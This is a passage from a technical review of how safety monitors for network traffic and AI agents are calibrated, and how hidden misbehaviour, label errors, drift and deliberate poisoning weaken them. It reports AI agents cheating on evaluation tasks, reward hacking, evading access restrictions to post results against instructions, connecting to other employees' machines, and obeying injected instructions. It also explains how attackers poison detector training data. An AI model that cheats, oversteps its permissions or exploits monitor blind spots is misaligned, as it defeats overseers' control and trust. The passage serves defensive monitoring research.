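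With fewer labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) examined whether products recommended by language models exist in a shop's catalogue. On Amazon data, correction preserved the order of the catalogues. On MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, only three labelled titles were missing from the catalogue, so an error rate measured on them could only be zero, a third, two thirds or one. Three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

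The correction is also harder to use when a judge misses most problems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when TPR − FPR is small, because the formula divides by it. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge of AI agents that handle customers' transactions found only about a fifth of the kinds of failure present. The judge flagged nothing in one batch, so there was nothing to correct. In batches with some flags, the correction multiplied the estimated failure rate by three to six. The researchers treat this increase as an illustration rather than a measurement.

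The researchers conclude that a flag rate near zero is uninformative about prevalence. They measured detection by type of failure, and a judge may be unable to detect some types at all, in which case no number of batches without flags would rule those types out. The conclusion would be too strong if the judge had an independent one-in-five chance of catching each failure. It would then miss 14 failures in a row less than 5% of the time, so a batch with no flags would probably contain fewer than 14.

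The error rates therefore have to come from labelled examples that include what the monitor misses. *EvilGenie* (2025), which presents a benchmark of reward hacking in programming tasks, reviewed every solution that at least one detection method had flagged and assumed that the rest were honest. This checks the false alarms well, but any hack that every method misses is counted as honest. The measured rate of hacking is therefore only a lower bound, and each method's TPR looks too high if there are such hacks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lacked reliable labels for testing its own monitors of AI agents, so it compiled the *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025). The dataset contains manually reviewed runs with behaviours such as reward hacking, along with a large collection of runs that reviewers confirmed as benign.

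## Network intrusion detectors retrained on live traffic

Security teams that look for break-ins on computer networks need fresh data repeatedly because normal traffic changes, whereas a developer who sets a threshold once has only one batch of data to worry about. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, list new services, shifting user behaviour, reconfigured infrastructure and new attacks as reasons a detector trained on old traffic loses accuracy. Teams therefore retrain their detectors on recent traffic, either on a schedule or when a statistical test detects a change.

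Thresholds go out of date too. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) describes a system that identifies ships by their radio signals. A threshold chosen for a 5% false alarm rate gave a rate of 20.9% when the researchers reused it ten or more days later. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) reports a similar problem for monitors that look for groups of accounts trying to copy an AI model by querying it. Thresholds set on early weeks led to alarms in 12% of later harmless weeks, although the target was 1%.

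Recalibration can fix this. On the ships, a new threshold brought false alarms back to 5.3% while detecting 88.8% of unknown vessels. But the researchers set that threshold on signals from registered ships whose identities they knew, so the negatives were verified. A team that recalibrates on last month's traffic doesn't know whether all of it is benign.

### How a missed attack becomes normal

An attack that the detector misses stays in the traffic that the team uses for the next round of training and calibration. Next month's detector may then learn it as normal, which makes similar attacks easier to miss, and those attacks enter the following month's data. Pseudo-labels, which a model assigns to new data itself, create this loop because every missed attack goes into the training set marked as harmless. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack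 detection* (2026) lists them among the usual ways to keep a detector up to date. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues cite a study by Kan and colleagues in which a self-updating malware detector got worse as it learned from its own unchecked labels.

The monitor from the earlier example can illustrate the threshold's part in the loop. Its scores have a mean of 0 for negatives and 4 for positives, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A million connections pass through it each month, and the team resets the threshold monthly to flag 0.1% of them. Attackers find that some attacks get through and send more.

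| Prevalence | Threshold after reset | TPR | Attacks missed | Alarms after reset | Alarms at a fixed threshold of 3.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.44 | 71% | 290 | 1,000 | 1,820 |
| 0.2% | 4.03 | 49% | 1,030 | 1,000 | 2,640 |
| 0.3% | 4.43 | 33% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,450 |
| 0.5% | 4.84 | 20% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,090 |

Attacks become five times as common and the number missed rises almost fourteenfold, but the team still gets 1,000 alarms a month. The alarms seem to improve, because the share of true ones rises from 71% to nearly 100%. Prevalence now exceeds the alarm budget, so the α/ε ceiling applies and a better detector would hardly help.

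A fixed threshold of 3.09, set on clean data, would keep the true positive rate at 82%. The staff would be sure to notice the extra alarms, which would rise to about 0.5% of traffic, five times what they had planned for.

The table assumes that the team sets each month's threshold on that month's traffic. If the threshold comes from the month before, a sudden rise in prevalence is visible until the next reset. When prevalence jumps from 0.2% to 0.3%, the old threshold produces about 1,490 alarms before the reset brings the number back to 1,000. A slow rise is much harder to see. If prevalence grows by 5% a month, it produces at most 50 extra alarms a month, and chance variation alone has a standard deviation of about 45. At that pace, prevalence would go from 0.2% to 0.5% in about 19 months.

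Staff can break this part of the loop by reading the alarms and removing confirmed attacks from the month's traffic before they reset the threshold, while leaving the false alarms in. The remaining attacks all scored below the old threshold, so they can't push the new one above it. A threshold that starts at 3.09 stays there. With prevalence steady at 0.5%, one that starts at 4.84 would fall to 4.26, 3.79, 3.42 and 3.21 over four resets. The team would have to read 1,000 alarms in the first month, 2,000 in the second and 3,000 in the third. The missed attacks would still be in the data that trains the score.

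### Thresholds that adjust continuously

Some monitors adjust their threshold after every example instead of once a month. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses the simplest rule of this kind,

new threshold = old threshold + η · (e − α),

where e is 1 if the example raised an alarm and 0 if it didn't, and η sets the size of the steps. Each alarm pushes the threshold up and each quiet step lets it sink a little. As long as the threshold stays within some limits, the long-run alarm rate is α, whatever the traffic contains and however much the monitor misses.

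Adding up these steps over any period gives

alarms in excess of the budget = (rise in the threshold) / η.

In the worked example, the monitor misses 80% of attacks once the threshold has risen by 1.75, from 3.09 to 4.84. With η at 0.05, that rise takes about 35 extra alarms in total, whether it happens over a month or two years. The team would expect 5,000 alarms over five million connections anyway.

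Gradual changes are harder to notice than sudden ones. Atarmla simulated a monitor with a budget of 10%. When all scores suddenly rose by four standard deviations, the alarm rate over a short window climbed to 26% before returning to normal. When they rose gradually by eight standard deviations, the rate never exceeded 14%.

A cleverer rule can't fully avoid the problem. Suppose that harmless change can move the scores up or down by at most v per step, and that the monitor must tolerate all such change. If an attack raises the scores by 2v per step while harmless change lowers them by v, the scores rise by v per step, as they could from harmless change alone. The monitor therefore can't raise an alarm more often than its false alarm rate allows, however far the attack eventually moves the scores. This is a worst case, since harmless change won't usually cancel half of an attack. The theorem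 also concerns shifts in every score, whereas rare attacks mainly affect the highest ones. The sum for excess alarms holds in both cases.

A slow change leaves a faint trace in the alarm rate. Each alarm raises the threshold and makes the next one less likely, so the rate over a long window varies much less than it would if alarms were independent. Atarmla found that a check accounting for this could detect changes two to three times slower than the usual check could, with no more false signals. But very slow changes would still go undetected.

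### Small models that vote

The loop depends on the detector learning from traffic that contains the attack. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Casting out Demons* (2008), tried to remove attacks from unlabelled training traffic. They reasoned that a particular attack usually appears in a short burst, while normal traffic recurs constantly. A model trained on a few hours of traffic without the attack should therefore flag it as abnormal.

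Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the training traffic into slices of a few hours each and train a small model on every slice.
2. Have every small model judge each packet in a second body of training traffic as normal or abnormal.
3. Calculate the share of models that judge the packet abnormal, giving more weight to models trained on more packets.
4. Remove the packet if this share is above a voting threshold V.
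5. Train the final detector on what remains.

With 100 equally weighted models and V at 35%, an attack that occurs in ten slices gets 90 votes against it and is removed, while one that occurs in 70 slices gets only 30 and stays. In general, the method removes only attacks that are absent from more than a share V of the slices.

The researchers recorded 500 hours of real traffic from three servers. They used 300 hours for the small models, 100 for the final detector and 100 for testing. They tried two existing detectors, Anagram and Payl, which analyse short sequences of bytes in each packet.

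| Server | Anagram before: TPR; FPR | Anagram after: TPR; FPR | Payl before: TPR; FPR | Payl after: TPR; FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| www1 | 0%; 0.07% | 100%; 0.10% | 0%; 0.84% | 77%; 6.6% |
| www | 0%; 0.01% | 100%; 0.34% | 40%; 6.0% | 61%; 10.4% |
| lists | 0%; 0.04% | 100%; 0.10% | 64%; 64% | 87%; 2.4% |

Before its training data was cleaned, Anagram had learned to treat the attacks as normal and missed all of them. Cretu and colleagues point out that making it more sensitive would only have added false alarms. Removing known attacks from the data with signatures from Snort, a widely used rule-based detector, raised Anagram's true positive rate to only 17–20%.

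The perfect scores may overstate the detector's ability, because the test traffic contained only four kinds of attack, all on forum software, and the researchers chose V to maximise detection. Even the detector trained on cleaned data would have raised about 775 false alarms on www1 for 99 attack packets, or about eight for each true alarm. The researchers proposed sending flagged packets to a heavily instrumented copy of the server, which would automatically check whether an attack had happened.

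The vote also removes rare but harmless traffic, so the remaining traffic is no better for setting a threshold than a set cleaned by Naive-Trim.

### Behaviour that appears in every slice

Voting works much less well when the attack is present throughout the training data. Cretu and colleagues put one attack packet into every slice and into the second body of training traffic. Detection fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%, while the false positive rate stayed the same or fell slightly.

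Attacks that change their form are easier to remove. The researchers added 20 disguised versions of malicious code to each of 100 slices and another 100 to the second body of traffic. No two versions looked alike, so the small models had not learned the ones in the second body, and their votes removed all 100.

Much of the behaviour that AI monitors are meant to detect is more like a constant network attack than a short burst. Users in distress write to chatbots every day, and a popular jailbreak can circulate unchanged for months. Splitting such data by time would not help a detector that learns a pattern from one or two examples.

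For persistent attacks, the researchers proposed that sites share models of the traffic they had excluded by vote, since an attack that is constant at one site may be a short burst at another. When the other two servers had caught the attack, the third could use their models to find the contaminated packets and retrain without them. This restored detection to 100%, with false positive rates of 0.10% to 0.26%, and took between 11 and 33 minutes. Deleting the shared patterns directly from the finished model took less than half a minute but raised false positives to as much as 0.71%, because traffic that is abnormal at one site can be normal at another. A dishonest partner could exploit this to get legitimate traffic removed.

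An AI developer could try the same with customers or products in place of sites. It would catch a campaign by one customer, but distress or a popular jailbreak would presumably appear across all of them and be missed.

### Deliberate contamination

Attacks can enter the training data by accident, but an attacker who knows that a team retrains every week can also contaminate the data on purpose. In *Integrity Attack Case Study*, Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) distinguish contamination that makes a detector miss attacks from contamination that disrupts normal users. Disruption can also weaken security, because a team that gets too many false alarms may turn the detector off.

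Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, studied the first kind on data from Abilene, a US research network. Their detector was designed to detect floods of traffic that would knock a victim offline. It used principal components analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which measurements vary most. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so four directions captured most of the variation. The detector treated variation along those directions as normal and scored each moment by the squared size of the remainder.

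PCA is vulnerable because it measures variation by variance, which extreme values can inflate. An attacker who adds traffic during training can make the direction of a planned attack look like ordinary variation, so that the attack itself leaves only a small residual for the detector to score. In this study, weekly retraining excluded anything the detector had flagged, but contamination that raised no alarm stayed in the training data. With moderate amounts of added traffic, the detector did hardly better than chance. Slowly increasing the contamination over several weeks produced just as many misses with far less added traffic.

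The ANTIDOTE defence changes the detector in two ways. First, it chooses the directions by the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead of the variance. Suppose traffic in some direction has a standard deviation of 1, and bursts of size 10 are then added to 5% of the measurements. The standard deviation rises to 2.4, so PCA may well treat the direction as normal, but the MAD rises only from 0.67 to 0.72. Second, ANTIDOTE calculates the threshold by assuming that the leftover traffic follows a Laplace distribution. The original calculation assumes a normal distribution, which has shorter tails, but large values were more common than a normal distribution predicts.

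Rubinstein and colleagues report that ANTIDOTE rejected more of the contaminated data than the original detector and kept a much better balance between misses and false alarms. Without contamination, the two detectors had almost the same error rates.

ANTIDOTE can work even during a long attack, provided that contaminated measurements remain a minority. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* reaches a related conclusion about a detector that compares each example with a moving average of recent data. Contamination is effective if nothing limits the attacker, but becomes very difficult if the attacker controls only a small share of the traffic and has to keep false positives low. Developers of AI monitors could limit an attacker's share of the training data by capping how many examples each account contributes, though an attacker with many accounts could get around the cap.

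### Checking a new detector against an old one

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues argue that a change in traffic doesn't by itself justify replacing a detector, because the retrained one may be worse. They tested updating on three public datasets. In some early experiments, always deploying the retrained detector did worse than never updating. Much of the harm arose because the new detectors had a quarter as much training data as the old one and had to use its preprocessing. When traffic changed gradually, raising their training data from 512 to 2,000 examples per class improved balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on attacks and on normal traffic) by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points. In thirteen chronological replays of real traffic, always deploying the retrained detector never did worse than never updating.

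That is reassuring about gradual change but not about the loop, because using a fixed number of examples per class requires labels, and nobody has labelled the missed attacks that cause the loop. The researchers also tried comparing the two detectors on a small labelled sample before each replacement, but this can reveal a loss only if the sample includes the kind of attack that was missed.

Without such labels, a team can keep running the old detector at its old threshold and count the alarms. In the worked example at 0.5% prevalence, the old threshold flags about 4,090 connections that the new one lets through. These could be harmless, since alarms can also rise without an attack. The threshold for ships' radio signals produced four times as many false alarms as intended after ten days, and no attack caused the increase. For the same reason, *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware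 Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) advises checking the alarm rate on clean traffic before taking a high rate as evidence of attack. The team can also inspect a sample of the connections. About three quarters of the 4,090 are attacks, so a sample of ten would probably include seven or eight. At 0.1% prevalence the share is 13%, and a sample of ten would include about one attack.

The old threshold is valid only for the old model's scores. If retraining lowered the average attack score from 4 to 3, a threshold of 3.09 would catch 46% of attacks instead of 82%, so the new model's alarm count would understate the rise in attacks.

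Keeping a record of every threshold change takes almost no effort. In the example, the threshold rises from 3.44 to 4.84 while the number of alarms stays flat. For thresholds that adjust continuously, Atarmla recommends that developers also state how fast a change the monitor would absorb.

The team can also keep a frozen reference set of examples from one period, which it never updates. A threshold of 3.09 flags about ten of 10,000 frozen negatives, and a threshold of 4.84 flags none. This check works even after retraining because it counts alarms rather than comparing scores from different models. A frozen set of known attacks would show TPR falling from 82% to 20%. The frozen negatives may include a few unnoticed attacks, but the number of these attacks can't grow.

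However, frozen sets become outdated. If harmless traffic has changed, even the right threshold may flag nothing in the old negatives. Atarmla notes that testing against a fixed reference suits cases where every change is suspicious, but not those where the monitor has to tolerate some change.

A reference updated with a delay is a compromise. Suppose that nearly all alarms are true and that prevalence grows by 5% a month. A threshold from last month then produces 5% more alarms than intended, while one from a year ago produces 80% more. But more harmless change also accumulates over the longer delay. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* recommends calibrating on whole past weeks, each compared with an earlier reference, because mixing accounts from different weeks destroys the clusters and trends that the monitor responds to. However, only one of the tests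 it compared over whole weekly populations stayed within its 1% false-alarm budget, at 0.7%. The others had rates between 2.9% and 14.2%. The successful test uses a ratio within a single group of accounts, so changes that affect all the traffic largely cancel out.

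## Monitors of AI agents calibrated on ordinary runs

Network traffic comes from many machines, most of them uninvolved in an attack, but every run used to calibrate a monitor for an AI agent comes from the model whose misbehaviour the monitor should detect. If the model sometimes misbehaves during ordinary work, 10,000 ordinary runs will probably include some of that misbehaviour. The agent might also influence its own calibration data.

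Agents also change what counts as one example. A run can contain hundreds of steps, such as commands, file edits and web searches, and the monitor may score each one. But an alarm concerns the whole run, which a person then has to review. OpenAI describes universal monitoring of complete runs for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, including the model's written reasoning.

### Misbehaviour in ordinary runs

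METR (2026) tested an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on software tasks in June. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task didn't allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software, though it didn't publish a rate.

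The model cheated so often that METR could not reliably estimate its time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that it completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR discarded the runs with cheating, it had no data left for several informative long tasks, and the estimate was 71 hours with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Similarly, if a developer deletes every suspicious run from a calibration set, the remaining runs might include few long, difficult tasks, and a threshold set on them could be so low that it flags honest work on such tasks.

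Test tasks differ from everyday work, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. But OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes similar behaviour during limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one case, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access and submitted its results on GitHub. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught such failures, and the company paused access to the model while it built new safeguards.

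OpenAI's post gives no rate either, but Forkast, a news site, reports that the company found misaligned behaviour on about 0.25% of real coding tasks with GPT-5.6. If 0.25% is the share of runs, a calibration set of 10,000 runs would include about 25 bad ones. These could account for up to a quarter of the alarms allowed by a 1% budget. With a budget of 0.1%, the α/ε ceiling would limit detection to 40% of bad runs.

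IT Brief UK's report on OpenAI's internal coding runs suggests a much lower rate, with moderate-severity alerts in fewer than one run in 10,000. The two figures may count different things, because a run can contain misaligned behaviour too minor for a moderate-severity alert. An alert also doesn't prove misbehaviour. OpenAI's customer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, explains that a flag means the agent's actions need review, and that monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate activity.

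### From steps to runs

Suppose a monitor has a false positive rate of 0.1% per step. If false alarms are independent across steps, the chance of at least one in a harmless run of 200 steps is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18%.

Steps in the same run are rarely independent, because an unusual task can make many of them look suspicious. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that the false positive rate per run can be anywhere from p to np, where p is the rate per step and n is the number of steps. In this example, the rate per run would be 0.1% if all 200 steps raised an alarm in the same runs, and 20% if no run had more than one alarm. Testing more individual steps can't narrow this range.

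The developer can solve this by giving each run the score of its highest-scoring step, and setting the threshold so that the chosen share of runs exceeds it. The developer then doesn't need to know how the steps depend on one another.

The share of contaminated runs also grows with run length. If one step in 10,000 is bad, independently of the others, about 2% of 200-step runs contain at least one bad step. A monitor calibrated to flag 1% of runs can then detect at most about half of the runs that contain a bad step.

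| Steps per run | Harmless runs with a false alarm, at 0.1% per step | Runs with a bad step, at one in 10,000 | Ceiling on TPR with a budget of 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.2% | no limit |
| 200 | 18% | 2% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 18% | 5.5% |

A rate of misbehaviour that looks negligible per step can therefore make a calibration set useless for an agent that works for days. But the share of bad runs is much lower if bad steps tend to occur together. If one step in 10,000 is bad and a misbehaving agent typically takes ten bad steps in the same run, only about 0.2% of 200-step runs are bad. A developer needs to know how many runs contain misbehaviour, which can't be worked out from the share of bad steps alone.

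To see what happens below the ceiling, suppose that the scores of harmless steps are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each bad run has one bad step, whose score has a higher mean and the same standard deviation. The table shows the effect when bad runs make up 2% of the calibration set, each run has 200 steps, and the budget is 1%.

| Mean score of a bad step | Threshold, clean set | Threshold, contaminated set | TPR, clean set | TPR, contaminated set |
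|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.89 | 4.26 | 55% | 40% |
| 6 | 3.89 | 6.0 | 98% | 50% |

Even on clean data, the weaker monitor catches only 55% of bad runs. It would catch 82% of the same bad steps at a false positive rate of 0.1% per step, but a bad step now has to stand out from the highest of 200 harmless scores. As with single examples, contamination lowers the stronger monitor's detection rate far more than the weaker one's.

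One threshold for all runs also flags harmless long runs more often than harmless short ones. If half of the harmless runs have 20 steps and half have 2,000, a threshold that flags 1% of them overall flags 0.02% of the short ones and 2% of the long ones. Nearly all the false alarms then come from long runs, which also have the most chances to contain misbehaviour. Separate thresholds for different lengths would make the false alarm rates more equal, but each would need its own calibration runs.

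Scoring a run by its highest step score works only if at least one step looks suspicious. OpenAI found cases in which each step could look acceptable on its own while the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. Its new monitor therefore reviews the whole run as it develops and can pause the run so that the user can examine it. If such a monitor produces a new score after every step, the highest of these can still serve as the run's score.

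### Thresholds from safe attempts

Gao's experiments show how hard it is to set a run-level threshold even when the labels are right. The most relevant one uses AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent reads data, such as emails, that contains planted malicious instructions. Gao had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, attempt each case up to ten times. An attempt counted as unsafe if the agent carried out the planted instruction. The monitor had to predict whether it would do so just after the agent had read the instruction, before its next action.

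The unit here is a case with its repeated attempts, but the arithmetic is the same as for a run with many steps. If an agent may retry a task, its developer has to pay for a review when any harmless attempt raises an alarm.

Of the 82 cases in the test set, 44 had only safe attempts, seven had only unsafe ones and 31 had both. For each case, Gao took the highest score among the safe attempts and, separately, the highest among the unsafe ones. The safe scores determine the threshold and the false positive rate, and the unsafe scores determine the true positive rate, so the 31 cases with both kinds of attempt count towards both rates.

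Without the outcome labels, a developer could only take the highest score from all attempts at each case. If the calibration set were like this test set, 38 of every 82 cases would include an unsafe attempt, a contamination rate of 46%. With a budget of 5%, no monitor could catch more than 11% of the cases that include an unsafe attempt.

Gao sets the threshold as follows:

1. Sort the highest safe scores of the calibration cases in descending order.
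2. For each position in the ranking, calculate an upper limit on the false positive rate that a threshold there would give. The limit holds with 95% confidence.
3. Choose the lowest threshold whose limit is within the budget.

With 100 calibration cases and a false positive budget of 5%, this sets the threshold at the second-highest score, for which the limit on the false positive rate is 4.7%. The conformal rule would have set it at the fifth-highest, because that rule keeps the false positive rate within the budget only on average over calibration sets.

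The stricter guarantee requires a minimum number of negatives,

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α),

where δ is the accepted chance of failure. With 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and a budget of 5% needs at least 59 negatives. By the same formula, a budget of 1% needs 299 and one of 0.1% needs 2,995. They have to be independent cases, so a hundred attempts at the same task count as one. On another benchmark, in which agents operate a website, Gao had only 23 calibration negatives and could set no threshold even for a budget of 10%, although the probe had an AUROC of 0.87.

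On AgentDojo, Gao compared a probe of the model's activations, a monitor that used only text and other visible information, and a combination of the two. The table shows false alarms among the 75 cases with a safe attempt and detections among the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt.

| Monitor | 5% budget: false alarms | 5% budget: detections | 10% budget: false alarms | 10% budget: detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
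| Visible information | 2 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Activation probe | 0 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 14 of 75 | 20 of 38 |
| Combined | 0 of 75 | 1 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |

At the lower budget, the monitors missed almost all the unsafe cases. Another version of the probe, which averaged activations over the whole prompt, had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases. At the higher budget, the monitors caught more, but 19% to 20% of cases raised a false alarm, about twice the intended rate.

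The extra false alarms are unlikely to be due to chance, because the activation probe would have had a 0.17% chance of raising 14 or more if the calibration and test cases had come from the same population. Contamination isn't the cause either, because AgentDojo checks outcomes automatically, and hidden positives in the calibration set would normally have lowered the false positive rate. The cause is probably a difference between the calibration and test cases, which contained different user tasks. The detection rates are also uncertain. Two detections in 38 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 18%, and the test had two fewer positive cases than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance.

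Gao doesn't test the effect of wrong labels, but the procedure would be sensitive to them. Suppose two of the 100 calibration cases each contain one unsafe attempt labelled safe, and these two attempts have the highest scores. The threshold for a 5% budget is then the lower of those two scores, however low the genuine negatives score.

The catch rate also depends on how many attempts are counted. When Gao counted only the first attempt at each case, the text-based monitor caught five of 14 unsafe cases (36%) at the 5% budget, compared with 5% when all ten attempts counted. More attempts give every case more chances to produce a high safe score, which raises the threshold. They also change which cases count as positive, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable.

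### A simple threshold or a sequential test

A monitor with a single threshold does not account for how evidence builds up during a run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* examines whether more elaborate methods do better. In its simple monitors, a separate model estimates after each step how likely the output is to be safe, and the monitor raises an alarm as soon as the estimate falls below a threshold. One version controls the false positive rate on average, and a stricter version controls it with a chosen confidence.

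The rival monitors, called e-valuators, learn a statistical model of the scores at each step. They combine the evidence from successive steps using a sequential hypothesis test, which allows checking after every step, and raise an alarm when the test result supports one.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* compares these methods on solutions to maths problems and on harmful conversations, not on agents that use tools. The simple threshold monitors kept false alarms within the budget. The e-valuators did too, except for one version that exceeded budgets of 5% and 10% on one model's maths solutions. Neither approach always caught more. One of the e-valuators had the highest TPR on red-teaming conversations, while the threshold monitors did best on another collection of harmful conversations. On the maths problems, the threshold monitors raised their correct alarms about halfway through a solution,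 earlier than the e-valuators. Early alarms are useful for agents because stopping a run can't undo the steps already taken.

The quality of the score mattered more than the method for setting the threshold. At a budget of about 30%, the monitors caught over 90% of one model's wrong solutions when a specialised model scored each step, but only around half when the score was the confidence of the model that wrote the solution. The lowest budget in this comparison was 5%, which is far too high for most safety monitors.

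Calibration requires a label for each complete output, whereas Gao's procedure requires one for each attempt. For the maths problems, another model produced the labels by comparing the final answer with the correct one. For the red-teaming conversations, the labels came from ratings of whether the attack had succeeded. Neither paper's main experiments include deliberately wrong labels.

Wrong labels in the calibration data can severely limit what a monitor catches. In the maths data, Mistral 7B, one of the two models tested, solved only 26% of the problems. If a developer had treated all of its solutions as correct, 74% of the calibration set would have been wrong solutions, and at a budget of 5% no monitor could have caught more than 7% of them. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90%, the ceiling would have been 50%. Wrong labels could do further damage to an e-valuator, because it also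 learns its model of the scores from the calibration data. It could therefore be a worse choice for a developer with unreliable labels, even if it is a better test when the labels are correct.

### Borderline actions

Often, no program can check whether an agent's run was harmless. OpenAI lists some low-severity actions that its new monitor missed. In one run, the model started a second agent session with a permissive setting that it didn't need. In another, without a good reason, it connected to its user's other machines and tried to connect to some that belonged to other employees. In a third, its commands kept hanging, so it tried to stop every process it had permission to stop.

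OpenAI counts these as misaligned actions, but another company might regard some of them as clumsy work. The label also depends on the user's instructions. Submitting results to GitHub is routine if the user asked for it, but a violation if the user said to post them only on Slack.

One view is that mildly suspicious but permitted actions belong among the negatives. Agents take such actions in ordinary work, so a monitor calibrated only on spotless runs would raise far more alarms in use than its developer expected. The opposing worry is that a monitor shown many such actions labelled as normal will learn to accept them, along with slightly worse ones. This can happen only if the actions are in the data used to train the monitor's scoring. In the calibration set, the same label moves the threshold by an amount the developer can calculate.

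Suppose a set of 10,000 runs includes 200 borderline runs and 20 that are clearly bad. Each run's highest score is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for ordinary runs, 2 for borderline ones and 4 for bad ones. The table shows three ways to set a threshold with a budget of 0.1%.

| Calibration set | Threshold | Bad runs caught | Alarms in 10,000 later runs |
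|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs only | 3.09 | 82% | 54 |
| Ordinary and borderline runs | 3.70 | 62% | 22 |
| All runs, unreviewed | 4.29 | 39% | 10 |

Treating borderline runs as normal lowers detection by 20 percentage points. Treating them as misbehaviour keeps detection at 82%, but staff then receive 54 alarms rather than the ten they might have expected. About 28 of these alarms concern borderline runs, 16 concern bad ones and ten concern ordinary ones. With the same monitor and threshold, the measured false positive rate is 0.1% if borderline runs count as positives and 0.37% if they count as negatives.

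A developer should therefore leave the borderline runs out of the calibration set if it can handle 54 reviews, and keep them in otherwise. Either way, it helps to label borderline runs as a separate group and report their alarms separately, so that a later change in the definition of misbehaviour doesn't require rereading every run.

The effect on the score is harder to predict. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) also used AgentDojo and looked at runs in which the agent had read a planted instruction but ignored it, so the run contained something suspicious but was harmless. When Sinha trained a simple probe on Qwen2.5-7B to distinguish unsafe runs from all others, it mostly learned to recognise the planted instruction. It perfectly separated harmless runs with an instruction from harmless runs without one, but its AUROC for predicting which agents would obey was only 0.67. Using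 only runs with a planted instruction raised this to 0.76, and a better type of probe reached 0.85.

This suggests that suspicious but harmless runs can sharpen a monitor. Safe prompts that resembled harmful ones had the opposite effect on Karne's classifier, which learned to treat their indirect style as a sign of safety. The positive examples may explain the difference. Every example used to retrain Sinha's probes contained a planted instruction, so its presence no longer indicated the label. A developer who labels permitted connections to other machines as negatives should therefore include forbidden connections among the positives, so that the monitor must learn to tell them apart.

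Even this may not carry over from one model to another. On Mistral 7B, a probe trained with Sinha's original method could predict obedience but ranked harmless runs with a planted instruction below those without one. Detectors that compare new runs with trusted ones have another risk, because borderline actions resemble the behaviour the monitor should detect. In Lyons Keenan and colleagues' tests, trusted examples weakened detection when they contained the same trigger as the inputs the detector was meant to catch.

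### Checking a calibration set

The most direct check is to read the calibration runs with the highest scores, as Label-Trim does for single examples. In the earlier example with the stronger monitor, about 200 of the 10,000 runs were bad and the budget was 100 alarms. Nearly all of the 100 highest-scoring runs were bad, so reading even five of them would reveal the problem.

Repairing the threshold takes longer. The developer would have to read nearly 200 bad runs and about 100 harmless ones, which would take around 75 hours at 15 minutes each. Reading only each run's highest-scoring step would be faster but could miss misbehaviour that is visible only in the whole run.

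Users can do some of this work. When OpenAI's new monitor pauses a session, the user reviews the session and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. These decisions could also serve as labels for calibration. But a user who wants the task finished may approve a run without reading it closely, and any misbehaviour in that run would then be put back among the negatives.

A developer with a collection of known bad runs can also test how sensitive the threshold is to contamination. The procedure is as follows:

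1. Split the known bad runs into two groups, keeping all attempts at the same task together.
2. Set a threshold on the calibration set as it stands, and measure how many runs in the first group it catches.
3. Add the second group to the calibration set as if its runs were harmless, and set a new threshold with the same budget.
4. Measure detection on the first group again.

Suppose the second group contains 50 runs and the monitor is again the stronger one. If the original 10,000 runs are clean, detection falls from 98% to 97%. If they already include 200 bad runs, detection falls from 50% to 40%. A large drop is a warning that hidden positives have already used up most of the budget. A small drop is less informative, because it could also mean that the planted runs score too low to affect the threshold. The detection rate in step 2 helps distinguish these cases.

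Both measurements use the same runs, so the developer only has to count those that score between the two thresholds. With 100 runs in the first group, about ten would score between them in the contaminated case and one in the clean case.

The result depends on whether the known bad runs resemble the hidden ones. OpenAI had a good source of known bad runs in its own incidents. It recreated a small set of environments in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again under the new monitor. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It also notes that the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier misbehaviour. A developer who measures detection this way has to check which of the repeated runs were actually bad, since counting a harmless one as a miss would make the monitor look worse than it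 is.

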